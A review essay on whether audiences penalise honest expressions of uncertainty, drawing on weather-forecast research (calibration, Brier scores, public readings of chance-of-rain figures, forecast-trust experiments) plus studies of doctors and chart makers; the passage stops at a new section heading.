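# Do audiences punish honest uncertainty? Evidence from weather, medicine, public dashboards and AI assistants

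## What honest uncertainty is, and how an audience can punish it

Uncertainty communication is the practice of telling people how far they can rely on a forecast, a diagnosis, a statistic or an answer. For example, a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain, a statistics office prints a range around its count of the unemployed, and a doctor mentions that a scan can miss things. Researchers in meteorology, psychology and medicine study how audiences respond to such statements, partly because many of the people who have to make them expect to lose trust by doing so. If admitting uncertainty does reduce trust, forecasters, doctors and the designers of AI assistants all have a reason to make answers sound more certain than the evidence allows.

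*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports that some scientists, journalists and physicians fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce people's trust in them. One doctor in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* (2024) described how hard it is to tell patients that you don't know what is wrong with them and still keep their confidence, though others in the study thought that hiding the doubt would do more harm. This fear can also affect what doctors tell patients. *Managing diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (2017) reviews work by Portnoy, who found that physicians who expected more of their patients to react badly to ambiguous information were more likely to make decisions for patients and to withhold an intervention that carried diagnostic uncertainty.

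Chart makers often leave out uncertainty, for several reasons. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, counted 449 charts that invited readers to draw an inference, all published in one month by organisations such as The Economist, FiveThirtyEight and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Only 14 showed any uncertainty. She also surveyed 90 chart makers recruited on Twitter, who were probably keener on the subject than most. Nearly half had meant to show uncertainty in some chart during the past year and then left it out. Asked why, 62% did not want to confuse or overwhelm viewers, 47% had no uncertainty figures to show, 26% did not know how to calculate them, and 17% did not want the data to seem questionable. Some of this group did fear looking unreliable, but far more worried about confusing viewers or lacked the numbers. Strydhorst and Landrum (2026), in *Too sure or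 not sure enough?*, still describe uncertainty as "routinely omitted" from science communication.

Leaving out uncertainty can do serious harm. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in which caveats from the underlying intelligence assessments were missing or too faint. The later Butler Review called this a serious weakness. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, regard the missing caveats as a key factor in bringing about the war.

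### Honesty, calibration and sharpness

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a weather forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches what the forecaster believes, quality is how well it matches the weather, and value is how much it benefits users. Honesty here means consistency, and an honest forecast can still be poor in quality. A forecaster can sincerely believe there is a 90% chance of rain, and say so, without knowing how often it rains on such days.

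The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff points out in *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, that no single outcome can refute a forecast between 0% and 100%. Checking the quality of such forecasts therefore takes many of them. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

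A forecaster who knows only the base rate (how often it rains in that place overall) can announce it every morning and be perfectly calibrated. Such forecasts lack sharpness, which is how far a set of forecasts departs from the base rate towards 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore judge forecasters by their sharpness, provided they are calibrated. Calibration comes first because it depends on the weather as well as the forecasts, whereas anyone can be sharp by choosing extreme forecasts.

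The Brier score puts both into one figure. Write each forecast as a probability $f$ and each outcome as $x$, with $x = 1$ for rain and $x = 0$ for a dry day. The score over $N$ days is the mean squared gap between them,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - x_i)^2,$$

and lower is better.

Three hypothetical forecasters make daily predictions for the same 100 days, and it rains on 20 of them. A gives a 20% chance of rain every day. B says "no rain" every day. C can tell some days apart. C gives a 50% chance on 30 days, and it rains on 15 of them. On the other 70 days, C gives a chance of about 7%, and it rains on 5.

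| Forecaster | Calibrated? | Sharp? | Brier score | Days right, read as yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20% every day | Yes | No | 0.16 | 80 |
| B: "no rain" every day | No | Completely | 0.20 | 80 |
| C: 50% or about 7% | Yes | Somewhat | 0.12 | 80 |

A's penalty is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ on each wet day and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on each dry day, for a total of 16 points over the 100 days, or 0.16 a day. B's penalty is zero on dry days and 1 on each of the 20 wet days, or 0.20 a day. C's penalty is 0.25 on each of the 30 doubtful days, 7.5 points in all, and about 4.6 points over the other 70, for an average of 0.12 a day. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, use a skill score that measures how much a forecaster improves on the base rate. A gave the 20% base rate every day, so A's skill is zero. C's penalty is about 24% lower than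 A's, and B's is 25% higher.

Few people keep such records. Someone who only remembers whether each forecast was right will credit B with 80 days out of 100, and C can't beat that score. Whether C's 50% is counted as "rain" or "no rain", C is right on 15 of the doubtful days and 65 of the others, which is also 80. Converting the forecasts to yes or no discards everything C knows about which days are risky. C looks even worse when judged day by day, because B has the smallest error of the three on every dry day, and four days in five are dry. B also sounds knowledgeable, while C's 50% sounds like not knowing, even though it marks days when rain is two and a half times as likely as usual.

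B's method would have produced more correct forecasts than at least one real forecaster did. In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts the geologist G. K. Gilbert's reply that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. But that method would have missed all 51 tornadoes, 28 of which Finley forecast correctly.

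How an audience keeps score affects what a forecaster has reason to say. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is $p$ and announces $q$. The expected Brier penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when $q = p$, so the forecaster does best by reporting an honest belief. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. If the audience instead counts the days a forecaster got right, a forecaster who believes there is a 20% chance does best by saying a flat "no". An audience that scores this way gives C a reason to forecast the way B does.

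### Ways of being unsure

The rain example is tidy because the doubt concerns an event and comes as a number. Most admissions of doubt are messier.

Speakers can express uncertainty about the world or about themselves. "There is a 60% chance that this works" gives stated odds, while "I'm not sure that this works" is expressed self-doubt. In an experiment by Lohre (2020), speakers who were uncertain about the world were rated 0.97 standard deviations more competent than those who were uncertain about themselves. The two ways of expressing certainty were rated about the same. Audiences that seem to punish advisers for uncertainty may therefore be reacting to the first-person wording.

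Uncertainty expressed in words is also easier to interpret in different ways than uncertainty expressed in numbers. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, then asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from one in five to four in five. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues contain a milder case. Some participants read that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed people, with a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. Others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range shows that the figure could be off by about 5%, but "somewhat" gives no size, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean a lot.

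Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which is about a quantity, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the strength of the evidence behind it. In a criminal trial, the probability that the accused is guilty expresses direct uncertainty. A lawyer who questions whether the forensic expert is competent or had the right data raises indirect uncertainty. People easily confuse the two. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same class, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link to be equally strong for both. The class doesn't indicate how large either risk is.

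Audiences' reactions to uncertainty may depend as much on its source as on how it is expressed. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, sort uncertainty into gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts, and numerical margins of error. In the research they review, audiences often react badly to disagreement and mostly neutrally or favourably to margins of error. Findings that audiences tolerate margins of error are therefore weak evidence of how they will react to scientists disagreeing in public.

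It also matters what honest uncertainty is compared with. Van der Bles and colleagues arrange expressions of uncertainty on a nine-step scale that starts with a full probability distribution. The eighth step is not mentioning uncertainty, and the ninth is explicitly denying it, as Dick Cheney did when he told veterans in 2002 that there was "no doubt" about Iraq's weapons. An experiment that compares a range with a bare number tests honest uncertainty against the eighth step, but a doctor or forecaster may have a competitor who denies any uncertainty.

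### What counts as punishment

An audience can make a speaker pay for doubt in several ways, and they need separate measures:

- Lower trust in the number: people rate a particular figure, forecast or answer as less reliable.
- Lower trust in the source: the person, body or system behind the figure seems less competent or less honest.
- Lower perceived competence. This is half of trust in the source, but it deserves its own measure because doubt can make a speaker look more honest and less able at the same time. Oncologists fear this reaction in particular, according to *Precision cancer medicine and the doctor-patient relationship* (2023).
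- Less satisfaction, as when patients rate a consultation lower.
- Less reliance: people act on the advice less often.
- Choosing a rival. One respondent told Hullman that politicians would not accept charts with uncertainty in them, because other analysts never show any and the more careful work then looks less valid.
- Lost custom: the patient changes doctor, the viewer changes channel, the user cancels. This is what a business worries about most, and an experiment can hardly observe it.

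Trust in a number and trust in its source need not change together. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

That pattern is roughly how a sensible reader should respond. British statisticians estimated that unemployment fell by 119,000 in the year to early 2019, with a margin of 96,000 either way, so the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from 23,000 to 215,000. Someone who hears the margin ought to trust the figure less than someone who hears only "119,000", who will probably rely on it too heavily. Van der Bles and colleagues also note that, on purely statistical grounds, a wider spread makes the central estimate less informative.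 Lower trust in the number is then a sign that people understood the uncertainty. Lower reliance can also be a gain if it reduces overreliance, which is acting on advice when it is wrong.

It is harder to say when a loss of trust in the source is fair. The statisticians who publish their margin are no less competent than before, so trusting them less for it looks like punishment. But an audience that drops A for C is being reasonable, because C's sharper forecasts reflect greater knowledge. Likewise, a patient who hears "I'm not sure" about something most specialists would know has learned something about this doctor's knowledge. Psychologists call treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic, and it works where confident speakers tend to be right. It fails with B, because on any one day a listener can't tell B from a forecaster who has good grounds for ruling out rain.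 A reasonable test of punishment is whether the speaker loses more trust than the doubt justifies, and few experiments measure that directly.

### Imagined scenes and real choices

Many of these experiments ask people to read a short text about a stranger and then rate the stranger. A low rating has no consequences for the participant, whereas changing doctors takes effort and ignoring a storm warning can be dangerous. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that low stakes may improve people's judgment by reducing stress, or worsen it by giving them less reason to try. In one study in the review *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (2022), researchers had 120 people respond to an imagined consultation, and also filmed real consultations with 36 Swiss general practitioners and surveyed 69 patients on how satisfied they were.

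Stated preferences are an even weaker guide to how people react to uncertainty. When the European Food Safety Authority tested the idea of communicating uncertainty for its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019), 96% of respondents called it at least helpful. The few who worried about public trust came mainly from industry and politics, and their concern was how other people would react. Participants in Lohre's experiment also said they preferred a leader who reports doubt honestly to one who plays it down, but they still rated leaders who expressed self-doubt as less competent.

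A single rating also misses how trust in a forecaster grows or declines over months as outcomes come in. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether repeated statements of uncertainty change that trust. This is a large gap for the choice between B and C, because a participant who meets each forecaster only once will meet B on a dry day four times in five.

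## How people understand a chance of rain

A chance of rain is one of the probabilities people see most often. The US National Weather Service has included it in public forecasts since 1965, and most weather apps now show it. In surveys since the 1970s, many people have misunderstood what the number means. This matters for trust because people judge a forecast by what they think it means. Someone who takes "30% chance of rain" to mean that at least some rain is certain will think the forecaster was wrong on most days with that forecast.

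### What the percentage refers to

The National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation (PoP) as the likelihood of a measurable amount of precipitation, about 0.01 inch (0.2 mm) or more, in a specified period "at any given point in the forecast area" (quoted in Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005, *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*). If a city has a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, any one house in it has a 30% chance of getting at least that much at some point that day. The number doesn't indicate how long or how hard it will rain. According to Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps*, a British consumer guide, a 30% chance could turn into a downpour that lasts the whole period or a five-minute shower at the end of it.

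The place causes the most trouble. One common way to work out a PoP starts with the forecaster's confidence $C$ that it will rain somewhere in the area, and the share $A$ of the area that will get wet if it does. The chance of rain at a point picked at random is then

$$\text{PoP} = C \times A.$$

Refinery29 (2021) gives the example of a 50% chance of rain over 80% of an area, which makes a PoP of 40%. The public sees only that product, which would also be 40% if the forecaster were certain of showers over two-fifths of the area or saw a 40% chance of rain everywhere. Snopes (2023) describes viral TikTok videos that claim a 30% chance means certain rain over 30% of the area. Certain rain over 30% of the area is one way to get a 30% PoP (with $C$ at 100%), but the videos present it as the definition. Their reading is right on average, because about 30% of the area gets wet per day over many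 days with a 30% PoP, but on any one of those days it could be all of the area or none.

Experts don't fully agree either. Refinery29 cites a study that found five definitions of "probability of precipitation" in common use among meteorologists. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, describe a method that calculates the chance of rain as the share of many computer simulations of tomorrow's weather in which at least 1 mm falls anywhere in the area. Interpreting a 30% forecast as "a 30% chance that it rains somewhere around here" is roughly right by that method but wrong by the National Weather Service's definition.

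### Which part people get wrong

By the late 1970s some American meteorologists wanted to drop probability of precipitation forecasts (PoPs) because surveys showed that many people misinterpreted them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) objected that nobody had checked whether people understood worded forecasts any better, and that nobody had separated confusion about the probability from confusion about the event it referred to. They gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

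Most people understood the percentages, but fewer understood what event they described. Ninety percent picked the right meaning for an 80% forecast, and 65% correctly converted a 20% forecast into odds of 8 to 2 against. Another 21% said that rain would come on "exactly" 2 of 10 such occasions, which is wrong only because of the word "exactly". Only 39% knew that a 30% forecast refers to any one point, while 56% thought it referred to rain somewhere in the area. People did no better when the forecast gave no percentage. For "precipitation is likely today", 28% chose the point and 44% the area.

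Murphy and his colleagues also asked why forecasters use probabilities. Of 78 people, 56 said it was to describe uncertainty, and 15 said it was because rainfall is hard to measure. Only 7 chose the cynical answer, that it keeps forecasts from ever being completely wrong. The group was small and unrepresentative.

In 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities a similar question. They offered three meanings for "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow": rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose days, which is the standard meaning, compared with between a fifth and a third of people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. People in those four cities most often chose time, and most often rated days as the worst of the three. One Milanese called a percentage of days "most absurd".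 Some people gave other interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expect rain.

Experience with probability forecasts of rain explained little of this. The mass media had carried them in New York since 1965 and in Amsterdam since 1975, while Athens had none, yet Amsterdam did not stand out from the other European cities. People who had lived with these forecasts for a larger share of their lives were slightly more likely to choose the "days" interpretation, with a correlation of 0.2. The explanations given to the public may be part of the reason. The Dutch weather service's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", which is the "region" interpretation.

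Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that forecasters leave out the reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to. They compare this omission to one by a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem on Prozac. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend explaining that a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means at least a trace of rain falls the next day on three of every ten occasions when meteorologists make this forecast. However, Juanchich and Sirota report that attempts to improve understanding with new formats and explanations have helped only slightly, if at all.

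### How the questions shape the answers

The results from Eugene and the five cities are hard to reconcile, but the two surveys offered different options. In Eugene, only 3% chose the time reading and 3% the region reading, while in Europe these were the two most popular. Over half the people in Eugene chose "somewhere in the area", which Gigerenzer and colleagues did not offer, so anyone in Berlin who held that view had to choose another answer.

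Even small changes in a question's wording affect how many people answer it correctly. In a 2006 survey of 1,520 American adults, Morss, Demuth and Lazo (2008) used two multiple-choice questions with slightly different options to ask what a 60% chance of rain means. Juanchich and Sirota report that 29% answered one correctly and 19% the other, but only 7% got both right. About 5.5% would have got both right if the two answers were unrelated, so a correct answer to one question was little evidence that the person understood the forecast.

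Juanchich and Sirota suspected that "30% of the days like tomorrow" puts people off because it is awkward and hard to picture. They wrote an alternative about the share of tomorrow's simulated forecasts that include rain, and more people chose the correct answer when it had this wording. They conclude that the public understands chance-of-rain forecasts better than earlier surveys implied. But in their pilot study of 121 people, 29% thought the new wording referred to a number of forecasters. Some of the improvement could therefore come from people who misread the forecast as meaning that 30% of forecasters expect rain.

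The best result comes from *That's not what my app says* (Vaughn, Sherman-Morris and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 563 American app users, which reports that most people interpreted the chance of rain correctly. For a 70% chance, 66% expected rain in most locations in the area, and for a 30% chance, 95% expected it in some locations. However, these answers describe how much of the area will get wet, an interpretation the earlier surveys marked as wrong. The question also asked people to tick everything they expected to happen, so it measured their expectations more than how they defined the percentage. Between 22% and 27% also linked the 30% forecast to the amount, duration or intensity of the rain, compared with under 7% for the 70% forecast.

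| Study | Who answered | Answer counted as correct | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 79 people in Oregon, mostly students | 30% chance at any one point | 39% |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 people in New York | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About two-thirds |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 647 people in four European cities | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | A fifth to a third |
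| Morss, Demuth and Lazo | US adults | Rain on 60% of days like tomorrow, in two versions | 29% and 19% |
| Vaughn and colleagues | 563 US app users | Rain in "most" locations (70%) or "some" locations (30%) | 66% and 95% |

Research in Germany's *How well do Germans understand weather risks* (2020) describes a German survey that used the stricter standard. Only a fifth of respondents knew what a 30% chance of rain in Berlin means. Many thought it meant that it would rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. The last row is therefore not evidence of progress since 1980. People seem to use the percentage as a rough scale, on which 70 is a lot and 30 is not much, but most couldn't reliably say what it is a percentage of.

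### The uncertainty people already assume

Many forecasts give a single value without any uncertainty, such as "a high of 20°C". Most people already expect some error in these forecasts, so a forecaster who adds a margin is not admitting to a flaw they hadn't suspected. In the survey by Morss, Demuth and Lazo, 95% of respondents expected the actual temperature to differ from a single-value forecast, and the most popular guess was within about 1°C either way. Peachey, Schultz and colleagues, in *How Forecasts Expressing Uncertainty are Perceived by UK Students*, asked 92 students in Manchester the same question in 2010. Only 3 thought that a forecast of 20°C meant exactly 20°C. The most common answer was 18–22°C, which is close to the real margin, since the Met Office said that 89% of its same-day forecasts of the high were within 2°C.

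Many people also expect forecasts to miss in a particular direction. Among the Manchester students, 44% gave a range that leaned below the forecast high and only 9% gave one that leaned above it. Joslyn and Savelli (2010) had found similar biases in the United States. They had also asked people to imagine a forecast low of 0°C and a potted plant that frost would kill. When Peachey and colleagues repeated this question, half the students gave exactly 0°C as their own best guess. But most gave figures up to 5°C away when asked how high or low the temperature could go without surprising them, so their best guesses alone didn't show how uncertain they were.

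People trust forecasts less the further ahead they look. Vaughn and colleagues asked app users to rate their confidence in forecasts on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.07 for one day ahead, 3.09 for five days and 2.54 for ten. The apps show far less difference between near and distant forecasts. The two most popular ones offered daily forecasts for 15 and 45 days ahead, with no loss of detail at longer range.

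So a forecaster who states a margin is mostly telling people something they already assumed. If the margin is about what they expected, they have little reason to hold it against the forecaster. A wider margin would tell them something new, but none of these surveys tested one.

The surveys of format preferences have the same gap. Peachey and colleagues asked students to choose between a channel that forecasts a high of 25°C and one that forecasts 24–26°C. Of the students, 56% preferred the range, 20% preferred the single value, and 14% liked both. But judging by the most common answer, most of the students' own ranges were wider than 2°C from end to end. They may have preferred the second channel because it seemed more precise than they had assumed a forecast could be.

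In another question, a cold front might arrive, and the high would be 20°C with it and 30°C without it. Only 13% of students liked a forecast that gave a single temperature, compared with 35% in the American survey. The three most popular forecasts, which 67–78% liked, all explained why the temperature was uncertain. Nearly twice as many students liked the same pair of probabilities with an explanation as without one.

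Of the students, 90% liked "chance of rain tomorrow is 20%", 65% liked "a slight chance" and 33% liked "1 in 5". Only 7% liked "the odds are 1 to 4", which also means 20%. Familiarity probably accounts for much of this. Understanding can't be the reason, because when the students explained a 60% chance of rain in their own words, two-thirds just restated it and only 4% mentioned anything like a share of similar days.

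Some people object to probabilities in forecasts. In 2011 the Plain English Campaign, a British group that fights jargon, gave the Met Office a mocking Golden Bull award for using "probabilities of precipitation". The group complained about the language and did not accuse the forecasters of knowing too little.

### How a misreading makes an honest forecast look wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains at a certain house on three of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But a resident who thinks 30% means it will rain for 30% of the day expects about seven hours of rain every day, and will think the forecaster wrongly predicted rain on the seven dry days. A resident who thinks 30% means it will rain over 30% of the region also expects rain every day, but has less reason to blame the forecaster when the house stays dry, because the rain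 may have fallen on the other side of town.

A resident who thinks that 30% is the chance of rain somewhere in the area will instead find the forecasts much too low. On a day of scattered showers, the forecaster may be 90% sure of rain somewhere and expect it to wet a third of the area, which gives a probability of precipitation of 30%. Rain then falls somewhere in the area on nine out of ten such days.

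The app survey shows how often people excuse a forecast under the region reading. Vaughn and colleagues asked people to remember the last time their app forecast rain and none fell where they were. Of the 334 who said it had rained nearby, 71% called the forecast accurate and 19% called it neither accurate nor inaccurate, so fewer than one in ten called it inaccurate. Of those who said no rain had fallen nearby either, 68% called it inaccurate. The answers rely on memory, and people who like their app may be more likely to remember rain nearby. The question also gave no probability, so the answers don't show how people would judge a 30% forecast on a dry day.

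In the same survey, people's trust in their app correlated strongly with how accurate they thought it was (0.77) and much more weakly with how often they noticed big jumps in the forecast (−0.22). These correlations can't show which way the influence runs, and the survey did not measure how accurate the apps really were. But if perceived accuracy does drive trust, forecasters could lose more trust from people mistaking calibrated forecasts for failures than from admitting uncertainty.

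Even people who understand what a chance of rain means may judge forecasters unfairly. Murphy and colleagues asked people in Eugene to imagine that it was raining by noon, and to rate morning forecasts of 0%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%. They rated the forecasts with higher probabilities better. This is a reasonable way to score a single forecast, and the Brier score would rank the five in the same order. But a well-calibrated forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain will get bad ratings on a tenth of those days, because it will rain. People who remember the rainy days and forget the dry ones will think this forecaster worse than the record justifies. Complaints of this kind are one reason for the wet bias in commercial forecasts.

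### Do preferences predict behaviour?

People say in surveys that they like probabilities, but that doesn't show whether they use them. Gigerenzer and colleagues came closer to testing this by asking at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for those who chose the days reading, 54% for the time reading and 51% for the region reading. These averages are close, but an hour's errand is a poor test of whether misreadings affect behaviour. Someone who is out for an hour has about a 30% chance of getting wet whether rain will cover 30% of the day or 30% of the city. The readings imply different risks when the activity lasts all day or covers a lot of ground. Juanchich and Sirota give the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance to mean certain rain, puts off the harvest and loses part of the crop.

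In hypothetical choices, people act on a lower probability when more is at stake. The Manchester students most often said they would move a picnic indoors at a 60% chance of rain, but most would start to protect elderly people from 40°C heat at a chance of between 10% and 50%. Their thresholds varied widely. In *Examining the use of weather forecasts in decision scenarios*, Morss and colleagues (2010) gave Americans a series of imagined choices and found that most did not follow the simplest cost-loss rule, which is to pay for protection whenever the chance of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the potential loss. They may have used the probabilities poorly, or they may have cared about things the rule leaves out.

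People's use of real forecasts is also hard to interpret. Scientific American's *The $31-billion question* reports, from the same 2006 survey that Morss, Demuth and Lazo used, that nearly nine in ten American adults checked the weather regularly. Most of them trusted forecasts for less than three days ahead. PoPs had been part of American forecasts for four decades by then and had clearly not driven the audience away, but people could hardly avoid them, because nearly every forecast included one. Better evidence would come from people who can choose whether to use uncertainty information. Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009) gave participants that choice in an experiment on protecting roads from ice, and 85% of those who had a single-value forecast chose to use the uncertainty information as well.

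## Trust and decisions when a weather forecast gives the odds

Susan Joslyn's laboratory at the University of Washington has tested whether including odds in a forecast improves people's decisions, and how their trust changes after some forecasts turn out wrong. In its experiments, people make the same kind of decision many times, see the weather after each one, and can earn money by deciding well. Some participants get a single value, such as "4 inches of snow". Others also get the chance of the event they have to guard against.

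### When a 40% chance is reason enough to act

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, analysed the decisions of 398 students who advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each student made 130 decisions, each with one forecast from two days ahead and another from one day ahead. Half the students also saw the chance of six inches of snow or more. Students lost 2 points each time they closed a school, for the make-up day. If they kept it open, they lost 6 points for road accidents when at least six inches fell, and nothing otherwise. They started with 332 points. Closing every time would have left them with 72, and they earned a dollar for every 32 points above 72.

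This is a cost-loss decision, a choice between paying a sure cost for protection and risking a larger loss. If the chance of six inches or more is $p$, staying open costs $6p$ points on average, while closing always costs 2. Closing is therefore cheaper when

$$6p > 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If protection costs $C$ and fully prevents a loss $L$, it saves money on average when the probability of the damaging weather, $p$, is greater than $C/L$. This rule suits someone who faces the choice often and cares only about the total cost.

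Suppose the forecast is for 5 inches. The instructions told students to close the school if they expected six inches or more, so a student with only this number would keep it open. But if there is a 40% chance of six inches or more, staying open loses 2.4 points on average, while closing loses 2. If the chance is only 20%, staying open loses 1.2 points on average and is the better choice. A student who sees only the 5-inch forecast can't tell which case applies.

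Thresholds also differ between users. If a school loses 4 points for make-up days, it should close only when the chance is above two-thirds. A forecaster who just advises closing has to pick one threshold for all schools, but giving the odds lets each school apply its own.

In the experiment, students who saw the probabilities were better at judging when to close. Their odds of closing were 44 times as high when closing was the better choice as when it wasn't, compared with 23 times for the other students. Judged by expected cost, though, they did better by an average of only 0.04 points per decision, or about 5 points (16 cents) over the whole task. The single-value forecasts already gave students much of what they needed, since a forecast of 10 inches implies a high chance of at least six.

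Most of the mistakes (65%) were decisions to stay open when closing was the better choice. That fits Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people would often rather risk a large loss than accept a small certain one.

### Salting roads on a winter night

The odds made more difference in an earlier experiment, which Joslyn and Jared LeClerc published in 2012. LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes it in detail. The analysis covers 284 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of a virtual budget and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $6,000, so salting was cheaper on average when the chance of a freeze was above one in six.

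All the students saw a forecast low temperature. One group saw only that, a second also saw the chance of a freeze as a percentage, and a third saw that chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). A fourth group got a recommendation from a computer aid that applied the one-in-six rule correctly. The forecasts missed by an average of 3.3°F on half the nights and 6.5°F on the other half.

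The order of the two halves turned out to matter, so LeClerc's main results come from the 150 students who had the more accurate forecasts first:

| What the forecast included | Average trust (1 to 5) | Expected cost above the best choice, per night |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 2.14 | $330 |
| Temperature and advice | 2.21 | $293 |
| Temperature and percentage | 2.58 | $223 |
| Temperature and frequency | 2.82 | $205 |

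Compared with giving the temperature alone, adding the odds as a percentage raised trust by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and adding them as a frequency raised it by about one standard deviation. These are large effects, although average trust stayed below the middle of the scale in every group.

LeClerc compared 22 pairs of nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of forecast error. When the errors doubled, students who had odds salted on 72% of these nights, up from 64%, while students without odds salted on 58%, down from 63%. Salting more was the right response because larger errors make frost more likely after a forecast of 35°F. Students without odds seem to have concluded that the forecasts weren't worth acting on.

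Trust fell in all the groups when the errors doubled. The dissertation's figures show that trust was higher throughout with odds than without them, but did not fall significantly less. Later papers from the laboratory nevertheless cite this experiment as evidence that odds reduce the loss of trust after errors.

Giving the odds made no significant difference to trust or decisions among students who saw the less accurate forecasts first. Their average trust in the more accurate forecasts that followed was 2.36, compared with 2.86 among students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Giving the odds may help a forecaster keep an audience's trust, but may do little to restore trust once it is lost.

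Percentages also had a drawback. When the chance of a freeze was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the odds salted less often than those who didn't, even though salting was the right choice. Students who reported using a percentage threshold set it at 31% on average, nearly twice what it should have been. Of the 155 students who saw the odds, only two described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. To the rest, a chance of one in five may have sounded low. This is a problem for warnings about hurricanes and other disasters, where people need to act on small chances because the possible loss is large.

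### False alarms and advice people ignore

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will often take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. A school that closes whenever there is a 40% chance of heavy snow will close needlessly on 60 of 100 such days. In the salting experiment, the computer aid recommended salt on 42 of the 60 nights with smaller errors, and on 25 of those 42 nights the temperature stayed above freezing. The students who received its advice followed it for an average of three nights before they gave up on it. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the aid calculated its advice and told others that the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved their trust or the expected value of their decisions.

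One proposed remedy is to issue fewer warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, compared this with adding the odds. According to the dissertation, they analysed decisions by 354 students, who each decided 60 times whether to salt. The penalty was now $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20% chance of a freeze. Different groups had aids that recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance, with or without the odds, and a control group had only the temperature.

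Raising the aid's threshold from 10% to 40% reduced the share of recommendations that were false alarms from 68% to 53%, but the aid then gave no warning of 11 of the 18 freezes. Average trust rose from 2.33 to 2.76 on a six-point scale, but students were no more likely to comply with the advice. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the odds improved trust, compliance and decision quality across the groups, although the gain in trust was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

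Even the most cautious aid in this experiment gave more false alarms than correct warnings, so we can learn little from the results about systems that are usually right. LeClerc also cites Baker's (1991) field research on hurricanes, which found that most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. People outside the laboratory may tolerate more false alarms than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

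Another salting experiment, with 170 students, combined correct advice with odds. Students made better decisions with both than with the temperature alone, whether the odds were given as a percentage or a frequency. But only the frequency raised trust significantly. Average trust was 2.77 with the frequency, 2.47 with the percentage and 2.43 with the temperature alone.

### Does changing a forecast cost trust?

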